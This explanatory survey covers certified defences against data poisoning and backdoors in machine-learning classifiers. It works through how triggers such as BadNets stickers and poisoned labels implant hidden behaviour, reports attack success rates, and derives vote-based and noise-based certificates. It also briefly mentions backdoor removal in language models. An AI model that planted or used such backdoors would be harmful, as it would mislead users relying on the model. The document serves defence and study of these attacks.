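# Certified Backdoor Removal and Guarantees Against Poisoned Training Data

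## What a certificate against a backdoor promises

Developers often train machine learning models on data from sources they do not control, such as the public web. Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. One possible result is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only on inputs an attacker has chosen, usually ones that contain a particular pattern called the trigger. A certificate against poisoning is a proof that an attacker who changes at most a stated amount of the training data cannot change a stated property of the model's behaviour, such as the label it gives to a particular photograph. Much of the work on such certificates concerns classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list.

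In the best-known example of a backdoor, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017, *BadNets*) trained a classifier of US street signs to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. In such an attack, the attacker adds the sticker to some of the training images and mislabels them, and ordinary training then teaches the network to associate the sticker with the wrong label. The backdoored network lost less than 1% of its accuracy on images without a sticker, so a customer who tested it on normal road photographs would have had little reason to reject it.

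Poisoning can also work without a trigger. An attacker can pick one photograph in advance and tamper with the training data until the model mislabels it, without altering the photograph. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this targeted poisoning and distinguishes it from availability poisoning, which makes a model worse overall and which routine accuracy monitoring usually catches. *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Hammoudeh, 2023) uses "poisoning" for attacks that change only the training set and "backdoor" for attacks that later change the test input as well.

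A proof about only one of those two steps guarantees nothing about the other. Some certificates, for example, cover small changes to a test image but not tampering with the training data. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) poisoned the training images and reduced the average size of the change that such certificates could cover.

### Threat model, budget and radius

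Every certificate holds relative to a threat model, which specifies exactly what the attacker may change and by how much. The limit on how much is called the poisoning budget. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, define separate attackers who replace examples, flip labels, add examples or remove them. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, also distinguish bounded changes, where each altered example must stay close to the original, from arbitrary substitutions.

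The amount of poisoning a certificate covers can depend heavily on the threat model. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certified classifiers on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs. In its best results, half of the test images provably kept their correct label despite up to 392 flipped training labels, but only up to nine inserted or deleted training images. The larger figure applies only if the attacker can change nothing but labels. The method behind it learns visual features from all the training images, so the proof no longer holds if even one image is tampered with.

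Papers also differ in how they count changes to the training data. Levine and Feizi use the symmetric difference, the number of examples that appear in one dataset but not the other. Altering an image therefore counts as two changes, one removal and one insertion. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) count the same way in *PECAN*, so they double the share of modified examples before comparing it with a certificate.

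The certified radius of a prediction is the largest budget for which the proof goes through. Write $A_D(x)$ for the label that a training procedure $A$ produces for input $x$ after training on dataset $D$, and $|D \ominus D'|$ for the symmetric difference between two datasets. A certified radius of $r$ then means:

$$A_{D'}(x) = A_D(x) \quad \text{for every } D' \text{ with } |D \ominus D'| \le r.$$

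The certificate only makes sense if the training procedure gives the same model every time it runs on the same data, which in practice means fixing the random seed. The certificate covers every dataset the attacker could produce within the allowed changes, including those that no known attack would produce.

A method is sound if every certificate it issues is true, and complete if it certifies everything that is robust. An unsound method is dangerous because a defender may rely on a false assurance. Incompleteness is less serious because it only understates robustness. For example, an incomplete method might report a radius of 2 for a prediction that would survive 20 changes.

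The simplest certificate that is both sound and complete covers changes to the test input of a linear classifier, which sorts inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. The distance from the input to that boundary, $|w^\top x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$, is exactly how far an attacker can push the input before the label can flip. Even here, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) points out that the radius a program computes can differ from the radius in the theorem and may not be sound. Completeness is much harder to achieve for poisoning because each changed training example can affect every parameter of the model. Sosnin and colleagues present the first method that is both sound and complete for models trained by gradient descent, and have demonstrated exact certification on small linear models.

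### Certified accuracy and attack success rate

Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least as large as that budget.

Suppose a model gets eight of ten test inputs right, and the certified radii of those eight are 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 9. Without any attack, accuracy is 80%. At a budget of 2, five inputs still count (those with radii 2, 2, 4, 5 and 9), so certified accuracy is 50%. It falls to 20% at a budget of 5, where only two inputs count, and to zero above 9. The two misclassified inputs may also have certified radii, possibly large ones, but they never count toward certified accuracy.

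The 50% is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, and the true figure is probably higher. Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the full budget on a different set of poisoned examples for each test input, whereas a real attacker has to settle on one poisoned dataset before training. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives a case with two test inputs, where the budget is enough to flip either prediction but not both at once. The input-by-input guarantee is 0%, yet no single attack can push accuracy below 50%. That paper calls this 50% the "certified accuracy" and the input-by-input figure the "certified fraction", while Levine and Feizi use "certified accuracy" for the input-by-input figure.

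Levine and Feizi point out that the older "certified defense" of Steinhardt and colleagues (2017) concerns overall accuracy and assumes that test data and clean training data come from similar distributions. It guarantees nothing about any particular input.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which an actual attack produces the output the attacker wants. To measure it, researchers pick an attack, poison a training set, train the model, add triggers to the test inputs and count the successes. Zhang and colleagues did this with a BadNets attack on 0.2% of the training images in a two-class subset of CIFAR-10. They counted an input as a success if the model classified it correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it. Against an undefended model, the attack succeeded 95.54% of the time. A defence that cut that rate to 1% would have beaten this attack at this poisoning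 rate and with these triggers, but another attack might do better.

Accuracy under the worst attack in the threat model therefore lies between certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and accuracy under the attacks people have tried, which is an upper bound. The gap between the two is often wide, and we can't tell from these numbers alone whether loose proofs or weak attacks are responsible.

### When the data is already poisoned

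A certified radius is easiest to picture with a clean dataset at the center and the attacker's possible versions around it. But defenders usually have only a dataset that the attacker may already have changed, and no clean copy to compare it with.

The certificate still works because distance between datasets is symmetric. If the attacker made at most $r$ changes to the clean dataset to produce the received one, then the clean dataset is also within $r$ changes of the received one. The defender computes the radius on the received data, and the proof covers every dataset within that distance, including the unknown clean one. Suppose the attacker had inserted three images in the example above, where the input has radius 4. Training without those three would have led to the same label, and the defender can know this without identifying them. With five inserted images, the proof no longer applies,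 although the label might still be the same.

The defender cannot learn from the certificate how many changes the attacker made. A radius of 4 helps only if the attacker made 4 or fewer, and the defender needs some other basis for assuming that, such as knowledge of who could contribute data. Gao and colleagues also proved limits on how many changes any learner can withstand when the attacker knows the test input in advance. If the number of changes grows more slowly than the dataset (for example, as the square root of its size), anything learnable in the standard theoretical sense remains learnable with certificates. If the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the data, this fails even for linear classifiers, and in the worst case the attacker can drive the expected error to 100%.

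A certificate shows that a prediction matches what clean data would have given, but the prediction can still be wrong. If a model trained on clean data would have mistaken a faded stop sign for some other sign, a certified prediction will repeat the mistake. Gao and colleagues' definition requires the claimed radius to hold whether or not the predicted label is right. They considered requiring this only for correct predictions, but it is usually uncertain which predictions are correct, and known methods already meet the stronger requirement.

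A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the input at test time. A certificate that covers only the training data guarantees that a model trained on clean data would have given the stickered sign the same label. If the sticker fools even a cleanly trained model, the certificate is true and the car still drives through the intersection. Zhang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for the case where both the clean dataset and the clean input are unknown. Whenever their method issues a certificate, the prediction on the stickered sign matches what a model trained on clean data would have predicted for the sign without its sticker, provided that the poison and the trigger each stay within a stated limit.

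### Three promises and two attackers

"Provable defence against backdoors" can refer to three different guarantees, and having one does not automatically give a defender the others.

The radii above all apply to the promise that a prediction is unaffected. The attacker in this setting can alter training examples and perhaps the test input. The defender runs the training, and Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that the attacker has no control over it. The proofs are possible because the defender can choose a training procedure that limits the influence of each example, for instance by training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their votes.

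A cleansed model comes with a different promise, which has to hold against a stronger attacker who supplies the whole model. In BadNets, the user outsources the training or downloads a finished network. The supplier may poison the data, change the settings of the learning algorithm or write the network's parameters by hand, as long as the network has the architecture the user asked for and passes the user's accuracy check. A limit on the number of poisoned training examples is meaningless against such a supplier, who may not have used any. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes both attackers and gives the defender the model's parameters and a small reference dataset in either case.

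Inspection alone may not settle whether a supplied model is clean, because Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Goldwasser and Shafer (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, therefore remove backdoors without first looking for them. They define secure backdoor mitigation, which turns a possibly backdoored model into one provably close to a clean model chosen without the attacker's influence. Their proofs rely on assumptions about the task's correct labels, which the attacker cannot choose.

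Certified unlearning starts with a list of training examples to forget, called the forget set. It proves that the updated model is statistically hard to distinguish from one produced without those examples. The basic guarantee doesn't involve an attacker, since the request may come from a person who wants their photographs withdrawn. When a defender uses unlearning against poisoning, the attacker is again someone who altered data, and the defender must already know which examples are poisoned. If the forget set contains only half of the poison, the procedure can fully satisfy its guarantee while the other half keeps the backdoor working.

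It is easy to confuse one promise with another. A large radius for one photograph does not show that the model is free of backdoors, because other inputs to the same model may have a radius of zero. Similarly, suppose a defender trains a voting ensemble on separate parts of a dataset but starts every member from the same downloaded network. A backdoor in that network can affect all the members at once. The certificate remains true because the downloaded network counts as a fixed part of the training procedure, but it only covers attacks on the dataset.

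### Why tests against known attacks were not enough

Most defences against backdoors come with no proof. Researchers notice something that known attacks have in common and build a defence around it. Some defences filter out training examples that look like outliers inside the network, others disable rarely used neurons, and others try to reconstruct the trigger. Hammoudeh objects that attackers can adapt to such defences, often with very little effort.

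Zhang and colleagues tested five empirical defences against a backdoor attack on malware detection. They poisoned 0.1% of a training set of 600,000 software samples, using a trigger that changed at most three of the 2,351 features describing each program. Without a defence, the attack disguised malware as harmless software 67.16% of the time. The best defence, a filter called Isolation Forest, reduced this to 28.74%, and the other four left it between 58.76% and 67.07%. The filters had trouble finding the poison because there was so little of it, which fits NIST's assessment that cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share. The test used only one attack, but one success is enough to show that a defence fails, and a defence that stopped every attack tried could still fail against another.

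The same limitation applies to recent work on language models. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removes backdoors by editing a model's weights, and assumes that the defender has identified the trigger and the rule for inserting it. Its experiments cover a limited set of synthetic attacks, none designed to evade this type of removal, and do not establish whether a removed backdoor can return after further training.

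## Proofs by counting votes among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation, the method behind the figure of nine inserted or deleted CIFAR-10 images, has a short proof. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and has the models vote on every input. Each training example is in exactly one part, so inserting or deleting one example can change at most one vote. An attacker therefore has to insert or delete many examples to overturn a lopsided vote.

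### Deriving the radius

The defender first chooses the number of parts, $k$, and a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by $k$ determines which part the example goes to. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values. The number must depend only on the example. If the defender assigned images to the parts in turn, an attacker who inserted one image at the front would move every later image into a different part and could change every model.

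Next, the defender trains one model on each part, sorting the examples and fixing the random seed so that the same part always yields the same model. To classify an input, the defender has each model vote for one label and picks the label with the most votes, breaking ties by a fixed ordering of the labels.

The proof does not try to work out what a poisoned example does to a neural network. It simply grants the attacker full control over the vote of any model whose part has changed. The most damaging use of that control is to turn a vote for the winner, A, into a vote for the runner-up, B, which narrows A's lead by two. (Turning a vote for some third label into a vote for B narrows it by only one.) After $r$ changes, A's lead is therefore at least $n_A - n_B - 2r$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the original vote counts. Checking this against every rival label gives the certified radius:

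$$r(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - \max_{c \neq A}\,(n_c + t_c)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Here $t_c$ is 1 if label $c$ would win a tie against A and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 50 models cast 31 votes for A, 12 for B and 7 for other labels. A leads B by 19 votes, so the radius is 9, half the lead rounded down. If nine votes switch from A to B, A still wins 22 to 21, but a tenth switch makes B the winner.

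An altered image counts as two changes here because its new pixel sum may move it to another part. The part it leaves loses a good example and the part it joins gains a bad one, so the attacker may control the votes of both models. A radius of 9 therefore covers nine insertions but only four replacements. If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can assign images to parts without using the labels. An image with a flipped label then stays in its part and affects only one vote.

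The defender can publish the hash function, because the proof already assumes that the attacker places every change where it does the most damage. *PECAN* also covers a trigger in the test input, which requires a further argument.

### What the split costs in accuracy

With $k$ models, the radius cannot exceed $k/2$, and it reaches that only when all the models agree. A large radius therefore requires splitting the training data into many parts, which leaves each model with little data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The last column of the table gives the budget at which certified accuracy is 50%.

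| Benchmark | Parts | Training images per part (average) | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Budget at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
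| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough that models trained on 20 images each reach 93% accuracy by voting, even though each model alone is right only half the time. CIFAR-10 is much harder, and going from 50 parts to 250 lowers ordinary accuracy by more than 14 percentage points. It also lowers the budget at 50% certified accuracy. The extra parts help only against larger attacks. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* reports runs of the same method in which 50 parts were slightly better at a budget of 10 (46.44% certified accuracy against 44.31%), but 250 parts were far better at a budget of 20 (34.01% against 19.36%).

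The method loses more accuracy on a task with many classes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tests it on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single model trained on all of them classified 52.53% of the test images correctly. With the data split into three parts, the vote was right 35.92% of the time. With 16 parts it was right only 18.29% of the time, even though 16 models can never certify more than eight changes. Wang and Feizi also used narrower networks as the number of parts grew, to save computation, but this explains little of the loss. A network about as narrow as those in the four-part ensemble reached 50.72% when trained on all the data, while the four-part vote reached 32.06%.

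Computation was less of a problem than accuracy. Training all 16 of the narrower networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large one. But classifying the 50,000 test images took the 16 networks 77.9 seconds, compared with 13.6 for the large one.

The proof works for any learning algorithm because it assumes that one bad example controls a whole vote, but this assumption often greatly overstates the attacker's power. Wang and Feizi tested it with a simple backdoor, pasting a black square onto randomly chosen training images and relabelling them. With 32 poisoned images, four times the most that 16 models could ever certify, the attack success rate was 70.27% against the single model and 22.51% against the vote. With a single black pixel as the trigger and 1,281 poisoned images, the rates were 67.36% and 0.35%.

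They think this is because splitting the data leaves each part with roughly the same share of poison but fewer poisoned images, and a network needs a certain number of them before it learns the trigger. But with the large square on 1,281 images, the attack succeeded about 99% of the time against both the single model and the vote. These attacks also scattered their poison at random, and an attack designed against the vote might do better.

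### Getting more out of the votes

A defender can also limit each example's influence by drawing random samples, as in bagging, an older technique that trains each model on its own random sample of the data. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a certificate for it. Imagine training a model on every possible sample of $m$ examples drawn with replacement from $N$, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of those models that vote for A and for the runner-up B. If the attacker alters $r$ examples, a random sample misses all of them with probability $(1 - r/N)^m$. Only the other samples can produce different votes, and in the worst case those votes all move from A to B. So A still wins, up to a tiny rounding term, whenever

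$$2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)^m\right] < p_A - p_B.$$

MNIST has 60,000 training images. If each sample contains 100 of them and the attacker has altered 100, a sample contains none of the altered images about 85% of the time, so a lead of 31 percentage points in the vote is enough to certify a prediction. Jia and colleagues reached 91.1% certified accuracy in this setting.

Bagging counts an altered training example as one change, while Levine and Feizi's method, which divides the data into fixed parts, counts it as two. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, their method certifies 92.11% of test images against 100 insertions or deletions, about the same as bagging, but 86.45% against 100 alterations. This comparison is rough because the two methods used different networks. On CIFAR-10, fixed parts did better against inserted images, certifying more than 46% of test images at ten insertions,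 compared with fewer than 40% for bagging.

Training a separate model on every possible sample of the training data is infeasible, so Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and estimated the vote shares from those. Their certificates therefore hold with 99.9% confidence across the whole test set. The chance that at least one certificate is wrong grows with each new input a deployed service receives, a risk that Levine and Feizi's certificates do not carry.

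Jia and colleagues also proved that their radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from the two vote shares alone, without assumptions about the learning algorithm. Finite Aggregation gets a larger radius by using more information. The defender cuts the data into $kd$ small pieces and gives each piece to $d$ of $kd$ models, so each model still trains on $1/k$ of the data. A changed example reaches $d$ models, the same share of the vote as before, but the defender can check how those particular models vote.

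Suppose $d$ is 4, and the four models that share a piece vote A, A, B and C. If the attacker wants B to win, capturing each A vote narrows A's lead over B by two, capturing the C vote narrows it by one, and capturing the B vote changes nothing. The total damage is 5, whereas a proof that ignored the individual votes would have to allow for 8. To certify a budget of $r$, the defender adds up the damage from the $r$ worst pieces and compares it with A's lead. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, this raised certified accuracy at a budget of 10 from 46.44% to 50.31% with no loss of ordinary accuracy, but it required training 1,600 models instead of 50.

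In the example with 31 votes for A and 12 for B, the other seven votes did nothing to protect A. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses such votes by adding a second round between the two leading labels. Each model gives every label a score, so its vote in the run-off goes to whichever of the two it scored higher. If five of the seven scored A above B, A leads the run-off 36 to 14. Ten flips leave A ahead by 26 to 24, so A's lead over B now withstands ten changes instead of nine.

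A run-off also gives the attacker new options. The attacker can lift two other labels above A in the first count, so that A never reaches the run-off, or get a third label into the run-off in B's place and have it beat A. Rezaei and colleagues calculate the minimum number of changes each kind of attack needs and base the certificate on the smallest. In the example, keeping A out of the run-off would take at least 15 changes. A third label would matter only if it could beat A with fewer changes than B needs.

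The run-off requires no extra training. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, Rezaei and colleagues took about 3 hours on one graphics card to train the models for a plain vote with a run-off, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with $d = 16$. Ordinary accuracy drops slightly because some models have to choose between two labels, neither of which they ranked first.

They also tried using the extra computation to train 16 networks on each part with different random seeds and average their scores before the vote. The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each model is trained on one fiftieth of the data.

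| Method | Networks trained | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 15 | Budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| Finite Aggregation | 800 | 60.55% | 48.85% | 34.61% | 19.90% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 800 | 61.71% | 51.18% | 37.12% | 22.08% |
| Averaged networks with run-off | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |

Rezaei and colleagues report a much higher 47.61% at a budget of 20 with 32 networks per part instead of 16. That jump is odd because the same doubling changed their traffic-sign results by less than half a percentage point. The figures for 16 networks are probably more reliable.

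### One budget for the whole test set

All of these figures assume the attacker can use the full budget separately against each test image. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) calculated how many predictions across the whole test set an attacker could change with a single budget. Their method searches over every set of models the attacker could control within that budget and finds the set that changes the most predictions.

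With 50 models and an attack budget of five, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one by one guarantees 5,864 correct answers, while the collective certificate guarantees 6,147. Finding the most damaging attack exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. Chen and colleagues therefore split the images into batches, give the attacker the full budget for each batch and add up the losses. The sum can overstate the damage but never understate it, so the guarantee still holds.

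A collective certificate guarantees a number of correct answers without identifying which ones, so someone worried about a particular stop sign still needs the radius for that image. The gain is also fairly small, which suggests that reusing the attacker's full budget for each image is not the main reason these proofs are loose. The assumption that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote probably matters more.

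Chen and colleagues also found that the guarantee depends heavily on how the defender draws the samples. When they drew 50 training sets at random, some examples ended up in several of them. Five well-chosen alterations could then affect more than half of the models, so their method certified nothing against an attack of that size. Assigning examples by a hash function, as Levine and Feizi do, restored the certified count to 5,864.

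### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how many poisoned examples any method can tolerate. If the best possible learner needs $n$ clean examples to get an input right, and the training set has $N$ examples, the limit is about $N/n$. The intuition is that with that many poisoned examples in the training set, a random sample of $n$ would contain about one on average, so the learner could no longer count on seeing enough clean data.

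For a given input, let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples with which some learner gives the right label with at least a set probability. The conjecture is that, for any learner trained on $N$ examples, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can make the right label no more likely than a random guess by inserting and removing about $N/n$ examples, up to a constant factor.

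Wang and colleagues proved this for two simple tasks. In the first, examples fall into $k$ recognisable groups and the learner has to learn each group's label. Learning the label of one particular group takes about $k$ examples, and the attacker only has to tamper with a fraction of the data on the order of $1/k$. In the second, the learner has to memorise the labels of $m$ unrelated inputs. This requires about $m$ clean examples, and tampering with a fraction on the order of $1/m$ is enough to defeat any learner.

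They found the same pattern in a third task, where each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points. They showed that a learner needs at least $k/\Delta$ examples, up to a constant, and that poisoning a fraction of about $\Delta/k$ of the training data defeats any method. Here $k$ is the number of classes, and $\Delta$ measures how much closer the input lies to the centre of its own class than to the next closest centre.

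Wang and colleagues give a more general argument for other tasks. Suppose the data could come from either of two distributions, and the right label for the input depends on which one it is. Let $\delta$ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same event. They proved that telling the distributions apart takes at least on the order of $1/\delta$ examples, and that an attacker can make $N$ examples from one look exactly like $N$ examples from the other by changing $\delta N$ of them on average.

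If $n$ is close to $1/\delta$, these two results give the conjectured limit of $N/n$. But $1/\delta$ is only a minimum, and a task might require far more examples. In that case, $\delta N$ would be much larger than $N/n$, and this attack would not show that the limit holds. The general statement therefore remains a conjecture.

If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence, in a limited sense. Giving each model $n$ examples divides the training set into $N/n$ parts. If A's share of the votes exceeds B's by a fixed margin $g$, the radius is about $\tfrac{g}{2} \cdot \tfrac{N}{n}$, which matches the conjectured limit up to a constant. Matching it requires the most data-efficient learner, and nobody knows what that is for photographs. The constant can also matter a lot in practice, since a method that tolerates 9 poisoned images and one that tolerates 45 could both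 match the limit in this sense.

It therefore helps to use models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues did this with stronger data augmentation, which trains on randomly distorted copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, their models needed about half as much data for the same accuracy, so the researchers could split the training set into twice as many parts. The certified budgets roughly doubled at similar certified accuracy, and on the traffic signs they more than tripled.

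Wang and colleagues also examined an apparent counterexample, a nearest-neighbour defence that had tolerated much more poison than Levine and Feizi's method when the required accuracy was low. The defence labels an image by the training images most similar to it, and it measured similarity with a hand-designed description of image edges. When they put a nearest-neighbour learner with the same description inside the voting scheme, the vote became about as robust. The defence's advantage had apparently come from a learner that needed less data.

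Pretraining helps in the same way. Jia and colleagues considerably improved their CIFAR-10 certificates by building on a network pretrained on ImageNet, but they had to assume that nobody had poisoned that network.

The conjecture also sharpens the limits that Gao and colleagues proved for attackers who control a fixed fraction of the data. It puts the breaking point at a fraction of about $1/n$, so easy tasks would tolerate a much larger poisoned fraction than hard ones. In the ImageNet experiment, even 427,000 images per model were too few to preserve accuracy, so $N/n$ was below three for those networks, which leaves almost no room for a certificate.

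The limit applies to attacks on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the limit may overstate the threat from attacks on overall accuracy, where the attacker must use the same poisoned dataset against every test input.

### Limiting when the attacker acted

A limit on the number of poisoned examples is hard to justify if the attacker can keep posting more of them online. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) limit the attacker's time instead. Every example carries a date, such as its publication date, and they assume the attacker cannot backdate anything. During the attack, the attacker may insert or delete any number of examples.

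They measure an attack in two ways. Its earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection. Its duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. The defender trains a new model each month on recent data only, and the latest $k$ models vote. If each model uses one month of data, an attack that began $\tau$ months before the end can reach only the newest $\tau$ models. The prediction A is then safe if, for every rival B,

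$$a_{\text{old}} \ge b_{\text{old}} + \tau + t_B,$$

where $a_{\text{old}}$ and $b_{\text{old}}$ count the votes for A and B among the older models and $t_B$ is 1 if B would win a tie.

Suppose there are 24 monthly models and an attack began eight months before the end. If the 16 older models cast 13 votes for A and 3 for B, A wins 13 to 11 even if the attacker gives B all eight of the newest votes. This holds whether those eight months contain ten poisoned examples or a million.

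If the limit is on the attack's duration, the defender has to check every stretch of months in which the attack could have taken place. A short attack also reaches more models if each one trains on several months of data. When each model uses $n$ months, an attack lasting $\tau$ months can affect $\tau + n - 1$ models (here $n$ is a number of months, not the number of examples as in the conjecture).

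Wang and Feizi tested this by predicting which of 41 news categories each of 191,939 HuffPost headlines, published between February 2012 and December 2017, belonged to. Each month's models predicted the categories of the next month's headlines. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time, and a vote among 24 monthly models was almost as accurate. For a sizeable share of the headlines, the vote's predictions were provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The figures for duration are lower because the attacker can choose which months to attack.

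This kind of certificate fails against a patient attacker, because someone who has been posting poisoned data for two years can control all 24 monthly models. The certificate also depends on trustworthy dates and on the pretrained language model that every monthly model shared, which Wang and Feizi used to convert headlines into numbers.

Old data can also hurt accuracy. Training on the latest 12 months instead of the latest month cut accuracy on world news from 59.00% to 25.56% because the topics in the news had changed, but it improved accuracy on slower-changing categories such as travel.

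The defender can have guarantees both against poisoning limited to a period of time and against poisoning limited to a number of examples. When each model trains on a single month, each headline is used to train only one model, so the same votes also give a radius in Levine and Feizi's sense. These guarantees rely on a fixed list of labels to vote on, and generated text needs a different kind of vote.

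## Proofs that cover both the poisoned data and the trigger

Levine and Feizi's certificates assume that the test input stays the same. When an attacker adds a trigger to it, even the models trained on unpoisoned data receive a different input, and their votes may change.

Zhang and colleagues measured this gap in their malware experiment. Levine and Feizi's 3,000-part vote labelled 33.91% of the disguised malware as harmless and certified those labels against as much poison as the attacker had used. The certificates were true, so an ensemble trained on clean data would have made the same mistakes.

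A guarantee against backdoors must therefore cover the test input too. Researchers have tried adding random noise to the data, and they have tried proving separately that each voting model ignores small triggers.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a single prediction with a majority vote over many randomly perturbed copies of the data. It became well known as a defence against changes to test inputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) added random noise to a photograph many times, had a network classify each noisy copy and took the most common label. If an attacker changes the photograph slightly, the noisy copies look almost the same as before, so the vote can't change much.

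Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to training labels, using linear classifiers. Suppose a task has two labels, and the defender flips each training label with a probability of 40%, trains a model, and repeats this many times. If an attacker has flipped one label beforehand, that example now carries the attacker's label 60% of the time instead of 40%. This changes the probability of any outcome by at most 20 percentage points, whatever the learning algorithm. A label predicted by more than 70% of the models therefore keeps its majority. The bound loosens as the attacker flips more labels.

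Binghui Wang and colleagues (2020) were the first to use smoothing against backdoors, adding noise to both the training set and the test input. They showed that a proof could cover both the poisoned data and the trigger. Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), who tried to improve on this line of work in *Cert-SSB*, point out that the guarantee was weak and the experiments were limited.

### Adding noise to the whole training set

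*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) developed the approach in more detail. The defender adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of every training image and trains a model on the result. The defender repeats this with fresh noise, up to 1,000 times in the experiments, and takes a vote among the models' predictions.

For the proof, it helps to treat the whole training set as one long list of pixel values, which is a single point in a space with a huge number of dimensions. If the attacker adds a pattern $\delta_i$ to training image $i$, the point moves by a total distance of

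$$\lVert \Delta \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2^2}.$$

The noise turns the original point and the moved point into two distributions of the same shape that differ only along the direction of the attacker's move, $\Delta$. Telling them apart is therefore as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are $\lVert \Delta \rVert / \sigma$ standard deviations apart, where $\sigma$ is the noise level.

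A label's share of the votes is the probability that the noisy training set falls in the region of this space where training produces a model that votes for that label. The region can have any shape, but the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, identifies the worst case. Among all regions with a given probability under one cloud, the one whose probability falls most under the other has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move.

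Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. After the move, A's share is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \lVert \Delta \rVert/\sigma)$, and B's is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \lVert \Delta \rVert/\sigma)$. A stays ahead whenever

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

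Suppose the noise level is 0.5, A gets 90% of the votes and B gets 10%. The inverse-normal values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is about 0.64. This limit applies to the combined change to all the images, so if the attacker puts the same pattern on 100 images, each copy can have a norm of at most $0.64/\sqrt{100}$, or about 0.064.

That is a tiny change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white has a norm of 1, so the certificate in this example does not cover even one such pixel change in a single training image. With 100 poisoned images, it covers changing one pixel in each by about 6% of the brightness range.

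More noise would increase the radius if the vote shares stayed the same, but it also makes the models worse. Weber and colleagues found that stronger noise lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones. The number of models also limits the radius. With 1,000 models and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote shows only that $p_A$ is at least about 99.3%, so at a noise level of 0.5, no prediction can have a radius above about 1.2.

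Changing the type of noise does not obviously help. Weber and colleagues also derived a condition for uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value in a fixed range. In the example with 100 images and one altered pixel in each, uniform noise with the same standard deviation would cover a change of only about 0.009 per pixel, about a seventh of the Gaussian figure. They also proved that the Gaussian radius is tight, meaning that nobody can guarantee a larger one from the two vote shares alone.

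### What the noise proof leaves out

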